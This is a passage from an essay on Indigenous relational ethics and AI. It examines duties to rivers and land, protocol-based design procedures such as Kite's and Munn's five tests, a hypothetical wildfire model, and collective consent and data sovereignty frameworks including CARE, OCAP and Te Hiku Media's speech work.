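Scanlon would have us look for a principle that everyone could accept. People downstream could reasonably reject "Anyone with a permit may take 2 percent", because 25 permit holders would take half the river, and favour a cap on the total instead. This is a strong argument for protecting the river, and it doesn't require a trustee. A trustee who can object only to pain might add something on behalf of fish in shrinking pools, while one who can speak for the river's health could object to much more. Te Pou Tupua could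 object on behalf of the Whanganui's health, but if the company already held its water right, the Act would leave that right intact.

Miller would say that the company depends on the river as soon as it uses the water to cool its servers. He thinks his theory extends from individuals to groups, though he says this merits discussion. If it does, the company acquires duties when it takes the water. Mutual support would have it consider what each party can do. The company can store winter water or cool its servers with air when the river is low, while the river has no such choices. Reciprocity would require it to give something back to the river itself, such as restored wetland, so a new sports hall for the town would not count. Decency would rule out taking water while fish are dying in the pools. These principles don't make taking 2 percent right or wrong in itself, because it could be decent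 in one month and indecent in the next.

O'Loughlin would want the company to work with the people whose land it is to find out who else is related to the river. The company would then have to ask whether taking the water breaks reciprocity between the river and its other relations, such as its eels or reed beds. Her measure also covers the rocks that supplied the metals in the servers, so a company that treated the river perfectly might still be doing wrong at a mine on another continent.

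All of these theories could support a permit that stops the company from taking water when the river is low. They differ most if every human being affected has agreed to the company taking water. In that case, no one has a complaint under Darwall's analysis, or under Scanlon's theory unless it includes a trustee for the river. Under Miller's and O'Loughlin's views, the river may still have a complaint. The people along the river would also want to know whose agreement the company needed, which is usually disputed when someone proposes a data centre.

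### Does dependence create a duty?

Dependence alone does not seem to create an obligation. A hostage depends on his captor for food but owes him nothing. Everybody depends on gravity, and many people now depend on software, but needing something seems to give a person only a practical reason to keep it working.

Miller can reply that he never tried to derive duties from dependence alone. He presupposes that we have obligations to land and offers kinship as the best explanation of them. This is a legitimate form of argument that scientists often use, but it gives someone who doesn't already believe in the obligations no reason to do so.

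Miller could also make better use of Sahlins. Mutuality of being means that relatives are intrinsic to *one another's* existence, but Miller's tests consider only whether I depend on the river, not whether the river depends on me. If kinship required dependence in both directions, gravity would no longer count as kin. Neither would the sun, although the Ojibwe whom Hallowell met called it their grandfather. The Whanganui saying already has this two-way form, because "the River is me" adds something to "I am the River". The hostage would still be a problem if his captor came to depend on him, perhaps for a ransom. And a river that nobody lives beside or uses would have no human kin, so Miller might not want to add this requirement.

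Another reply draws on Kuokkanen's idea of the gift. If the land has sustained me, I have received something, and people who receive gifts should be grateful and take care of the giver. A sceptic will say that we owe gratitude only for benefits that someone meant to give. The reply will convince people who think the land is alive and generous, but they are the least likely to doubt that they have obligations to it.

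Our feelings might provide some independent evidence of obligations. Elmore uses what Scanlon calls a remorse test, in which feeling that I have wronged a particular being is a sign that I had a duty to it. Elmore feels this way after shouting at his dog over something trivial, and someone who grew up beside a river may feel it if they find the river polluted. Elmore attributes other people's lack of remorse towards animals to a cultural bias in favour of human beings. But a sceptic can attribute remorse towards a river to a different upbringing, and we can't use the test to decide who is right.

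### When everything is kin

If duties come only from relationships that already exist, strangers may have no protection. Elmore borrows Scanlon's example of a friend who would steal a kidney from someone else to save you. You would have reason to worry about that friend, since he values you only because he happens to like you. Elmore sees a similar arbitrariness in how people love dogs but eat pigs. He therefore bases duties on the capacity for relationships, much as Metz does, and so he also excludes rivers.

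Miller can avoid the problem by relying on Campbell's statement that wahkohtowin once meant the whole of creation. But then he faces the same objection as O'Loughlin. Everything is related to something, so her measure excludes nothing, including the smallpox virus and the data centre as well as the river.

One reply is that the measure isn't meant to exclude things. Including something in the moral community doesn't settle how to treat it, just as a court that hears every citizen's case hasn't thereby decided any of them. Wehrheim asks how anyone could justify picking a strawberry if the moral community has no boundary. Drawing on Viola Cordova, she answers that we may pick and eat it, but will probably want to treat it with respect as we do so.

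A duty to take respectfully is enough for strawberries, but the data centre's owners would readily accept that duty and still take the water. Respect must sometimes mean not taking, and we still need a way to tell when it does.

The difficulty is greater when relatives have conflicting interests. Trout, which people introduced to New Zealand's rivers in the nineteenth century, eat small native fish. But trout also have relationships with the river and with the anglers who fish for them, so either removing or leaving them would break some relationships. O'Loughlin's measure counts all of these relationships, so it doesn't settle what to do. She also leaves open her own hardest case, the mine at Kiruna, deferring to future work what living well with the rocks there would involve.

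Defenders can fairly say that every theory has this problem. A mother who can attend only one child's school play does not conclude that she has no duties to the other child. Miller, unlike O'Loughlin, can also give more weight to closer ties. He says that his duties to the land where he lives are more pressing than his duties to the land where he grew up. But favoring closer ties won't always give the right answer. The trout may be closer to an angler than the native fish are, and the anglers of a prosperous town may have lived beside the river longer than a refugee family who drink from it.

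These theories leave conflicts to judgment, and O'Loughlin says that people who pay attention to their relations should exercise that judgment together with others. This is a reasonable answer for a community with time to talk, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide on a water permit by a deadline.

### Relatives who do harm

Some of the relationships that make us who we are have been terrible. Nobody can fully understand the Métis Nation without reference to the Canadian government, which hanged the Métis leader Louis Riel in 1885. The government would therefore seem to be kin on Miller's second test, and a violent father might pass both tests.

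Miller can say that we use the tests to identify kin and the four values to judge whether the relationship is good. He says that reciprocity helps us understand when relationships are failing, and we may have claims against failing relatives as well as duties to them. On this reading, calling the Canadian government kin to the Métis is not absurd, because it would mean the government owes them a great deal. Zoe Todd, a Métis scholar whom Miller cites, reasons similarly about oil, which she counts as kin because it is part of the Métis homeland. Oil does great damage when a pipeline leaks into a river, but Todd blames the people who extract and transport it, not the oil.

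On O'Loughlin's account, the basic wrong is breaking a relationship by violating dignity or reciprocity. A violent husband has already done this, so his wife does not commit that wrong by leaving him.

Miller's reliance on order is harder to defend. He judges what is decent partly by how a relationship of that kind works when it is going smoothly, and a household can run smoothly because the wife never objects to anything. If order settles what is decent, she can't appeal to decency against the order of the household. Miller also says that we should look at the needs and capacities of everyone in the relationship, and he could protect the wife by letting those needs decide when they conflict with smoothness. But her needs would then explain much of what her husband owes her, and someone who had never thought of morality in terms of kinship could recognise them too.

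## From obligations to design procedures

Miller and O'Loughlin leave hard cases to the judgment of people who know the relationship, which an engineering team usually doesn't. The team starts with a budget, a launch date and a list of features, and has often made most of its decisions before anyone thinks about the river or the people beside it. A procedure can't supply that judgment, but it can specify whom the team has to talk to and how early.

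Many Indigenous peoples already have such procedures. Protocol is a community's established way of entering, conducting and ending a relationship properly, and it covers everything from formal ceremony to how a grandchild behaves towards a grandparent. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) extends it to AI. The paper points out that engineers also write protocols, which define a successful exchange between machines and so contain assumptions about proper behaviour. It adds that developers may think they are making a product, but "they are actually building a relationship to which they should attend."

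### Seven guidelines

The members say that they don't speak for their communities and that their guidelines are not a substitute for a relationship with a particular community. They label the list "v.1" and don't rank its items. They don't say what would count as a breach, but their wording rules some things out.

1. Locality: a team should design a system in partnership with a specific Indigenous community, so that the system helps to care for that community and still connects to wider concerns. A company that pooled recordings from forty nations into one "Indigenous assistant" would breach this, even with a signed form for every recording.
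2. Relationality and reciprocity: a primary aim of the design should be to represent how humans and other beings depend on one another. An irrigation tool that treats the river only as a supply of water fails. AI systems also belong to the circle of relationships, but each community decides their place in it, so a developer can't simply announce that a chatbot is a relative.
3. Responsibility, relevance and accountability: a system has to be useful to the community it is for, and its makers must answer to that community before anyone else. The makers of a health app would breach this if they reported to their investors every quarter and to the community once, at the launch.
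4. Governance from protocol: the rules for using an AI system should grow out of the community's own protocols, which may need adapting. Suppose that people may tell a certain story only in winter. An archive that offers it to every user all year is in breach, however respectful its opening ceremony was.
5. The cultural nature of computing: designers should know their own assumptions and have some way of accommodating other people's. Calling the default settings neutral is a breach.
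6. The extended stack: the team should judge the whole system ethically, including the mines, the power supply and the scrap.
7. Data sovereignty: communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data, and they decide when to share it. A team that trained its model first and asked afterwards would be in breach, whatever licence it then offered.

The fifth guideline is easier to accept than to follow, as some of the members found. At the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days on Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises an object in a picture and gives the Hawaiian word for it. The team included the Kanaka Maoli historian Noelani Arista and the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf. Although they shared the right values, they had to build the app from language software that other people had designed around non-Indigenous ways of using language, and from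 digital dictionaries with flaws left over from colonial scholarship.

A community could also follow most of the guidelines and still treat outsiders badly. Running Wolf's short story in the same paper is set in a future Hawaiʻi that has regained its sovereignty and requires visitors to carry an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The state penalises people for using languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. Such a system would be local, founded on the community's protocols and accountable to the community, but the guidelines would not make it accountable to the visitors it penalises.

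### The extended stack

Engineers describe a computer system as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, then the operating system, and the application at the top. Reviews of AI systems usually cover only the upper layers, which contain the data and the model. The working group extends the stack in both directions. Its evaluation starts with how people extract materials and energy from the earth and ends with how the materials return there. The rule at every stage is to do no harm.

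A team training a model would therefore have to find out who mined the metal in its processors, which river's water cooled them, and where the processors went after the data centre replaced them. Most teams rent their computing and could not answer these questions. They can, however, ask the provider and refuse to sign a contract without an answer, so for many designers the sixth guideline would mainly be a rule about purchasing.

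Paul's *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (2025) reaches a similar position by drawing on the American environmental justice movement, without relying on any one nation's framework. Two of its principles go further than the working group's sentence about materials. One calls for cleaning up lands and waters harmed by past uses of technology, and the other calls for empowering people who want to live without a given technology.

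Taken strictly, "do no harm" would forbid every computer now on sale, because every supply chain causes some harm. Since every company would break the rule, it couldn't be used to tell careful companies from careless ones. Designers could instead read it as a duty to find out what harm they are causing, reduce it and repair the rest, which they could carry out. That reading requires a limit on how much unrepaired harm is acceptable, but the working group doesn't set one.

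### Kite's procedure

Suzanne Kite, the Oglala Lakota artist who co-wrote *Making Kin with the Machines*, works out the lower layers of the stack in the most detail in "How to Build Anything Ethically," an essay in the same position paper. She wrote it in discussion with two relatives, Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis, and with the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. She takes the protocol for building a sweat lodge, whose stones her family regards as grandmothers and grandfathers, and asks what each step would be for a computer. Building something in what Lakota people call a Good Way means fulfilling every step. She says she is drawing on her own family's teachings and not speaking for all Lakota.

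Four steps come before any building:

- The builder apprentices. Nobody begins with a lodge of his own, but by keeping the fire for someone else. A computer maker would begin by studying with people who know about computing, ethics and mining.
- The builder identifies a need, such as a family's need for a place to pray. The computer maker has to say why anyone needs the device.
- The builder identifies everyone the work affects. For a computer, Kite lists the communities where the raw materials come from, the materials themselves and their surroundings, the people along the transport routes, those who assemble the machine, and those who use it.
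- The builder gathers materials and gives something for them. A lodge takes sixteen willows, and the person who cuts them offers tobacco, or a piece of hair if there is no tobacco. For a computer, Kite suggests fair wages for the people and, for the land, repair to a healthy state.

The fourth step also sets a limit on taking. Stover says people should not take what can't be replaced in a reasonable time, and should sometimes look elsewhere "instead of decimating an entire family of willows". Because cobalt, unlike willow, doesn't grow back, Kite concludes that computers should eventually need no newly mined material.

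The next stage is construction, in which the makers of a lodge tie the willow poles with coloured cloth and pray at each crossing, so that the frame has a meaning as well as a function. Kite thinks that circuits could have both too. Fire Keepers heat the stones, which corresponds to arranging the processor and memory with care. Singers wake the spirits of the stones, as a programmer sets a program running. The songs do the most complex work in the lodge, as the algorithms do in the computer. Transformation follows, when water turns to steam in the lodge, or current in the computer turns into information that people can understand.

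Two steps remain once the object works. The makers first announce it, which for a lodge or another object with a spirit means holding a feast. The makers of a computer would name it and tell everyone on the earlier list what they had built and why. The last step is the death cycle. When a lodge is no longer needed, its stones have crumbled and everything else can return to the earth. A computer would have to be easy to repair, reuse and recycle, and its makers would be responsible for that.

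The early and late steps are the most useful. Few technology companies make a team prove a need before it starts, and a team that took the second step seriously might decide to build nothing. The middle steps read more as an analogy. An engineer who accepted all of them would still not know how to lay out a memory chip differently. Kite partly deals with this by turning the procedure into eleven questions, such as who the knowledge keepers are and how to end the process ethically. She asks them of eight "streams", which include data collection, software architecture, compensation and governance, for a total of 88 questions for one AI system. She admits that this can be overwhelming and that some of her proposals are not yet possible.

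### Munn's five tests

Kite's procedure is for people making something new. Luke Munn, a digital cultures researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted one that people could also use to judge existing systems. In *The five tests*, Munn (2023) borrows his procedure from Sir Hirini Moko Mead, a Māori scholar of Ngāti Awa. Mead devised the tests for matters that tradition does not address, such as surrogate motherhood and genetic engineering, and stressed that working through them leads to one possible Māori position.

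The first test concerns tapu, the state of being set apart or restricted. The dead are highly tapu, yet facial recognition databases store their pictures alongside those of the living. The Māori scholar Karaitiana Taiuru, on whom Munn relies, compares the government's collection of head shots to the colonial trade in preserved Māori heads. Munn thinks that a technology that flagrantly violates tapu may deserve no further discussion. An engineer could fix this fault by storing pictures of the dead in a second database, but no accuracy test would have revealed the problem. Other cases need more than separate storage. A place where somebody has drowned is tapu until a ceremony lifts the restriction, so a mapping system would need people with the authority to change its records as well as a list of sacred sites.

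The second test is whether the technology damages or enhances mauri, the life force of a person, place or thing. Munn suggests a scoring method that the Māori engineer Kepa Morgan developed for water. Assessors rate a project's effect on mauri in four spheres, from −2 (destroys it) to +2 (enhances it). In Morgan's case the ecosystem counted for 40 percent, the hapū for 30, the community for 20 and the whānau, or family, for 10.

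Suppose a data centre scores +2 for families and for the community, +1 for the hapū and −2 for the ecosystem. The weighted total is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.8, or +0.1, so the project gets a slightly positive score even though it destroys the mauri of the river. Adding up scores lets a gain in one category offset ruin in another, which a kinship duty to the river was supposed to prevent. The assessors could avoid this by refusing any project that scores −2 in any category.

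If a project fails either test, the third, take-utu-ea, applies. *Take* is the breach, *utu* the response the parties agree on, and *ea* the state of satisfaction that follows. In Mead's example, a drug company that didn't warn patients of known side effects accepts responsibility and pays them. The matter isn't over until the balance is restored, whereas a court can order damages that leave the injured person as angry as before. For AI, Munn suggests that utu might mean removing training data, rewriting code or paying compensation. He thinks companies won't do this unless laws force them to accept responsibility. It is also hard to say who committed the breach when one firm collected the data, another trained the model and a ministry used it.

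Fourth, Mead looks for precedent, including in traditional narratives. Munn retells the story in which Tāne fights his way up through the heavens to fetch three baskets of knowledge. Taiuru likens data to these baskets, and Munn concludes that Māori should grasp data, or at least contest it, rather than leave it to others. But one of the three baskets held knowledge of evil that harms humans, so a more cautious reader could use the same story to argue that some data should never be collected.

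The last test is a set of principles to fall back on: whanaungatanga (kinship and its support), manaakitanga (care and hospitality), mana (the standing of those involved), noa (making something new safe and ordinary) and tika (what is right). They leave a lot of room for interpretation. Under whanaungatanga, Munn asks whether a platform helps people connect with their relatives and colleagues, which nearly any messaging app does. Taiuru applies the same five tests to a sentient AI in *A Maori cultural perspective of AI machine sentience* and interprets whanaungatanga more strictly, saying that the developers and the families whose knowledge is in the data should support one another as a single family.

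Munn calls his own measures "somewhat improvised and incomplete", but he worries more about co-option, in which companies adopt one or two Māori concepts and change nothing else. He may have made this easier by suggesting that each test could be weighted by its importance to the developer and the users. A developer could then give tapu a low weight, though Munn began by treating a flagrant breach of it as the end of the discussion. He illustrates the five tests with separate examples and does not apply all of them to any one product.

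### Before the harm and after the release

In Kite's procedure, makers have obligations from the moment they consider making anything, whereas courts usually become interested in a product after it has hurt someone. The Kogui of the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in Colombia put the beginning even earlier. *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People* (Campbell, 2026) contains a statement by two Kogui, Mamo Vangelio Moscote Alberto and Saka Rosa Mamatacán Sauna, who say that a thing exists in living thought, which they call Aluna, before it exists as matter. Someone who doesn't believe in Aluna can still accept that the time to object to the face database was when somebody decided what would go into it.

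The obligations also extend to the dead, since Kite wants builders to consider the community's past members along with its present and future ones. Builders can owe something to people who can no longer be helped or hurt, because knowledge that a people has passed down often comes with conditions its earlier members set. Anyone who accepts the knowledge accepts those conditions too, much as an executor is bound by a will. Builders can also still repair land that earlier mining damaged.

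In Lakota decision-making, people consider the next seven generations. Kite applies this to seven generations of AI as well as of people. Companies might go through seven generations of models in a few years. Seven human generations take nearly two centuries, and only that longer period is enough to account for the waste from a mine.

Trusts for unborn grandchildren offer a reply to the objection that nobody can have a directed obligation to a person who doesn't exist yet, since the trustees owe the money to whoever those grandchildren turn out to be. The prayers for unborn children that Deloria describes rest on a similar assumption. This reply works well for a builder's own descendants, but extending it to the descendants of strangers beside a distant mine requires the wide kinship that Miller and O'Loughlin defend.

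Releasing a product doesn't end the obligation either. Kite says that the creators of an object are "responsible for the effects of its creation, use, and its afterlife". This is more plausible as a duty to respond, which might mean repairing a fault, warning people or taking the product back. Nobody could safely sell a knife if it meant blame for everything a buyer does. Some of this duty is already law, as European manufacturers have to pay for collecting and recycling old electronics.

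Software makes the duty harder to keep in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them. Yet a community may want its own copy so that no company can switch it off. The builders then have to deal with most of the possible problems before they hand over the model, and the people who hold the copy take on part of the responsibility.

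### Trust and deadlines

All these procedures require time with people, which project managers tend to treat as another task to schedule. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher at the University of Michigan, explains why this fails. In *Time as Kinship*, Whyte (2021) describes kinship as relationships of responsibility. A responsibility works in practice only if the relationship has qualities such as consent, trust and reciprocity. In *Too late for indigenous climate justice*, Whyte (2020) also includes accountability and says that such qualities "require a long time to establish or repair".

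His everyday example is mentoring. A mentor and a student who have built up trust can take on difficult problems together. Where such relationships have a history of hierarchy and oppression, trust may be out of reach in the short term even if both people are committed to it. A manager who is late with some code can sometimes hire more programmers, but hiring more consultants doesn't speed up trust in the same way, because people come to trust someone by seeing what he does over the years, above all when keeping his word requires a sacrifice.

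Whyte compares urgency to playing chess against the clock. With little time left, a player falls back on familiar moves without asking where he learned them. Governments and companies in a hurry fall back on acting without Indigenous consent, as the promoters of the Mareña Renovables wind project in Mexico did before it collapsed in 2018. Whyte told the National Observer in 2019 that when people feel something is urgent, "they tend to forget about their relationships with others".

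One obvious objection is that some problems are urgent, and Whyte agrees that climate change is. He says that repairing these relationships may take too long to prevent some of the dangers, and that a relational tipping point has already passed. But he considers the work on relationships urgent too, because people who put it off until the emergency will have no partners in it. Time alone is also not enough, since a government and a nation can deal with each other for a century and trust each other less at the end.

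### A wildfire model

Several nations in what is now California, including the Karuk and the Yurok, have long set small fires to clear undergrowth and encourage useful plants. State and federal authorities suppressed the practice for much of the twentieth century. Suppose a state fire agency has eighteen months of funding to build a model that predicts where large fires will start. It has satellite images, weather records and maps of past fires, and it wants to add what one nation knows about when and where to burn.

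An ordinary review would look at fairness, privacy and transparency. It might find that the model misses more fires near the reservation than near the towns, because the reservation has fewer weather stations, and this would be well worth finding. Here is how it would compare with a review that followed Kite's questions and the working group's guidelines:

| | Fairness, privacy and transparency review | Protocol-based review |
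|---|---|---|
| Whom the agency asks | Technical and legal reviewers, and each elder who gives an interview | The nation, through its own knowledge keepers and authorities, on behalf of plants, animals and descendants as well |
| When | After it has a design, and again before launch | Before it decides to build anything, and for as long as the model runs |
| What can stop the project | Unequal error rates or a breach of privacy law, and usually only until the agency fixes them | No real need, a refusal by the nation, or harm that the agency can't repair |
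| What the agency gives back | A report, and perhaps a fee for each interview | Whatever the parties agree on, such as paid work, control of the data, or support for the nation's own burning |

The two reviews conflict in places, and an agency could get full marks on the first by doing things that the second forbids. To protect privacy, the agency would remove the elders' names, but a listener may need to know who is speaking, and by what right, to judge how far to rely on what they say. To be transparent, it would publish the sites that most affect its predictions, and strangers could then find the places where people gather plants.

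Kite's first two steps would change the project most. Agency staff would spend at least one season working under the nation's own fire practitioners before recording anything. They would also have to ask what the nation needs, which might not be a prediction. The authorities stopped its people from burning for generations, so they could reasonably answer that they need permits to burn, and that burning would prevent more large fires than a model would.

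There is also a practical reason to keep the relationship going after launch. Whyte quotes Oscar Hatfield, an elder of the Siletz in Oregon, on eel hunters who used to wait each spring until winged carpenter ants came out. Hatfield says the weather has changed so much that people can't rely on such signs any more. If the agency had stored a sign like that as a fixed rule, its model would keep applying it after the elders had given it up.

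The nation may agree and later change its mind, but engineers can't easily remove one source of knowledge from a model trained on everything together. The agency should therefore keep the nation's knowledge in a separate component, on the nation's own computers, so that the rest of the system still works without it. The agency has to make that choice at the start, which is one reason to ask the nation early.

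There is still a deadline, because the fire season will come whether or not anyone trusts the agency. The agency can't honestly set "obtain consent by March" as a milestone, because that assumes the nation will agree. It could run a model on satellite and weather data for the coming season and spend as many years as it needs building the relationship. If the nation refuses, its knowledge should certainly stay out of the model. It is harder to justify letting that refusal stop a warning system built without the knowledge, because fires threaten the neighbours' houses too.

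### Abundant Intelligences and the missing evidence

The largest attempt to build AI along these lines is the Abundant Intelligences programme, which several members of the working group later joined. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, argue that AI's problem lies more in its theory of knowledge than in its ethics. Researchers usually define intelligence as a property of a single agent pursuing goals, and so leave out the relationships in which people learn what is worth doing.

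The programme has three strands. One looks for ways to combine Indigenous and mainstream research methods, another imagines AI systems that communities would want, and a third works on technical problems, including languages with few recordings and land management. Local groups called pods do the work:

- One in Canada, with Haudenosaunee and Niitsitapi (Blackfoot) advisers, is developing ways for AI systems to draw on the two peoples' stories.
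- One in Hawaiʻi is designing tools for farmland that combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge and aim at reciprocity with the land instead of maximum yield.
- One in Aotearoa New Zealand works on Māori language, health and genealogical data through wānanga, or intensive deliberation.
- One at Bard College in New York, where Kite works, is exploring wearable devices and Lakota practices of dreaming and song.

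Each project moves through six overlapping phases. The team listens to the community, imagines a system with it, puts the relevant knowledge into a form that a computer can process, develops models, tests them with the community, and brings the result into everyday use. The third phase is the riskiest. Wehrheim's warning that nobody can copy and paste Indigenous knowledge applies most directly to it, and Lewis and colleagues concede that joining the two kinds of knowledge may prove "too difficult" or may not change AI as they hope. They also expect difficulty maintaining relationships across distant communities, fitting shared knowledge into Western property law, and persuading people who have good reason to distrust researchers. To reduce these risks, they plan agreements under which communities keep their rights and share the power to decide how others use their knowledge. Unlike Kite's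 second step, none of the six phases involves deciding whether to build at all, although a community could use that shared power to refuse.

The results so far are mostly methods and meetings. The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI* reports a main grant of almost $23 million, and Abundant Intelligences lists 48 researchers on a six-year plan that leaves the main technical work for the last two years. The programme began in 2023, so that work would start in about 2027. In New Zealand, Tikanga in Technology (2025) reports that a team including Whaanga has been using wānanga to work out protocols for storing Māori data in repositories for AI.

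In July 2026 the programme and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held a two-day gathering. According to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026), more than 230 people attended and over 600 watched online. The jury's two winning prototypes were LandLens, which helps nations assess the cumulative effects of land developments, and SAI Cheese for Health, which gives dental care advice. Both came from a separate seven-week Mila training course, not the pods. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports that the teams designed their systems to run within the communities, with no data leaving the network.

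Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of outcomes for any of these procedures. The working group, Munn, and Lewis and colleagues don't report one, and a prize for a prototype is not an evaluation of outcomes. How much this matters depends on the claim. If a fire agency has an obligation to ask a nation before using its knowledge, that obligation holds even if the predictions don't improve. But Lewis and colleagues also say that a wider range of knowledge will produce "more effective and socially relevant computing systems", which researchers could test. For the wildfire model, they could compare its forecasts with and without the nation's component, and check after five years whether the nation still wants it running.

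## Consent over data, language and land

A fire agency can ask a nation for its knowledge of burning, but a nation can't consent as an individual does, by clicking "agree". Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has met the same problem with a computer model that speaks Māori in the voice of one woman, Katipa. Many universities would have treated her signature as enough to release the model. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026), Keegan is instead discussing it with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which Katipa belongs, because "guardianship of this needs to sit with them".

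### Why one signature is not enough

On a Cartesian account of the individual, consent is simple because a person owns her voice and may give it away. On a relational account, Katipa speaks as she does because particular people spoke to her, and they may have a claim on what she received from them.

Part of the case for collective consent is that a person's data, such as her genetic test, usually describes her relatives too. People can accept this whatever their view of personhood. Relational accounts add that a person may lack the authority to consent alone. A grandson who learned a story on condition that he tell it only in winter can't sign it over to an archive. If a river is kin to a whole people, the family living on its bank can't agree to its diversion on everyone's behalf.

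The Māori computing researcher Kevin Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, he says that information about a family or tribe is "inherently collective", because many people hold it at once. This is clearly true of a genealogy, though less clearly true of one person's blood pressure. But researchers who collect blood from enough members of a tribe will learn about the tribe. In 1990 researchers at Arizona State University began taking samples from the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon and had a high rate of diabetes. Researchers later also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples. The dispute was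 mostly about what the donors had understood when they signed. But a study of inbreeding describes the whole tribe of several hundred people, so even a perfect consent form for each donor would have left out the other members.

Under European data protection law, a company has to tell a person what it is doing with her data, give her a copy if she asks, and stop if it was relying on her consent and she withdraws it. She can use these rights against anybody, including her own community's council. But the protection generally ends when she dies, and it doesn't cover data from which a company has removed everything that could identify her, even if the data still describes her tribe. The law also doesn't recognize a people as a party that can consent, and companies can often use data without consent by showing a legitimate interest in it.

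Collective control alone is also inadequate, because a woman could find her voice in a tribal archive she never agreed to join, or be unable to publish an account of her violent family because it concerns her relatives. For shared material, it seems best to require agreement from both the person and the people, so that Katipa could block a release on her own but would need her people's agreement to allow one. For testimony about someone's own life, that person's agreement should be enough. It will often be hard to separate her life from her relatives' lives, and a relational account of personhood makes this harder.

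### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-known instrument for collective decisions is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. The four opponents, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, all later endorsed it. Its central idea is free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people can agree to a project or refuse it, without pressure and before it begins.

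The Declaration forbids states to move peoples off their lands, or to store hazardous materials there, without their consent. For mines, dams and other projects, it requires states to consult a people through its own representative institutions "in order to obtain" consent. Governments tend to read this as a duty to seek consent, while many Indigenous lawyers read it as a duty to obtain it. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent, as well as consult them, for large projects with a major impact on their territory. The Saramaka are descendants of maroons, so the ruling also bears on Lebrón Ortiz's point that people can rebuild a relationship with land after losing one.

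Because the Declaration isn't a treaty, its force depends on national law. In 2021 Canada's Parliament committed the federal government to bringing federal laws into line with the Declaration, but Alberta has no such statute. Canadian courts enforce a duty to consult, which the Supreme Court set out in the Haida Nation case of 2004. The more serious the likely effect on a nation's rights, the more consultation the government owes. However, the court said this duty gives a nation no veto while it is still proving its claim. A government can complete a consultation by listening and responding, without getting the people's consent.

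Armada-Nowlit Energy wants to build a 19.8-megawatt gas plant and a data centre near Wabasca, Alberta, on the traditional territory of the Bigstone Cree Nation. *Energy firm apologizes to Bigstone Cree Nation* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the company met only with the municipal district. In November 2026 its chief executive apologised to the Nation. He accepted "without reservation" that the Nation had not given free, prior and informed consent, and agreed that joining a tour of a facility did not count as consent.

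The municipal council says that the data centre would stand on the site of an old gas plant and that its cooling would use as much water in a year as an average local home uses in two weeks. On a relational view, the company needs consent because it is entering the territory of people who have duties there, so it should ask even if the project will do no harm. If consent served only to prevent damage, a project this small would hardly need it. The apology would mean most if it came with a willingness to give up the project should the Nation refuse, but the company's request to "start fresh" leaves open whether it is willing.

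### CARE and OCAP

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that advocates adapted the term from cloud computing, where "data sovereignty" means that data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored. In the Indigenous usage, the nation the data came from should govern it, wherever it is stored.

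The CARE principles, which Hudson co-wrote, came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. CARE complements the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of sacred sites that fully met the FAIR principles would be a problem because it would make information about the sites easy to find and reuse. Authority to control is the most important part of CARE. Without it, outsiders could decide what would benefit a community and act on that decision. CARE has no enforcement body, so it depends on universities, funders and governments adopting it as a rule.

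First Nations in Canada began developing the OCAP principles in 1998 for a health survey that they ran themselves. In such a survey, the four principles would work like this:

- Ownership: the community owns the results collectively, as a person owns information about herself.
- Control: the community decides whether there will be a survey, what it asks, and who may analyse the answers.
- Access: members can get at data about their community whoever holds it.
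- Possession: the community keeps the data physically, on its own machines or with a steward it has chosen.

Possession makes the other principles much easier to enforce. If a ministry holds a community's survey data, the community has to rely on the ministry's promises, and a journalist or a company may be able to obtain the data under freedom of information law. KSL's *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* describes a community, Wiikwemkoong in Ontario, that runs its own data centre to help preserve its heritage.

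Keolu Fox, a Kanaka Maoli geneticist, and his colleagues want to do this on a larger scale. Sapignoli and Hudson describe the group's proposal, Earth Friendly Computation 574, for small data centres on tribal lands that would run on renewable energy under Indigenous stewardship. The 574 is the number of federally recognised tribes in the United States. Fox models the project on the *ahupuaʻa*, the Hawaiian system of managing land from the mountains to the sea, in which people may take only what the environment can sustain.

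### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In over 30 years, it has built an archive that includes more than 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers. It wanted software that could transcribe Māori speech, which required recordings paired with the correct text.

In 2018 the team worked with elders and ran a campaign called Kōrero Māori, in which people recorded themselves reading phrases aloud. Sapignoli and Hudson report that 2,500 contributors recorded more than 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing about 300 hours of labelled speech. They credit the result to the broadcaster's relationships with its community.

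Te Hiku's speech recogniser reaches 92 percent accuracy for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori with English. The lower figure matters because many speakers switch between the two languages. According to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the team built the recogniser with a toolkit from the American chip company Nvidia. Te Hiku controls its data, but it is not independent of the large technology companies.

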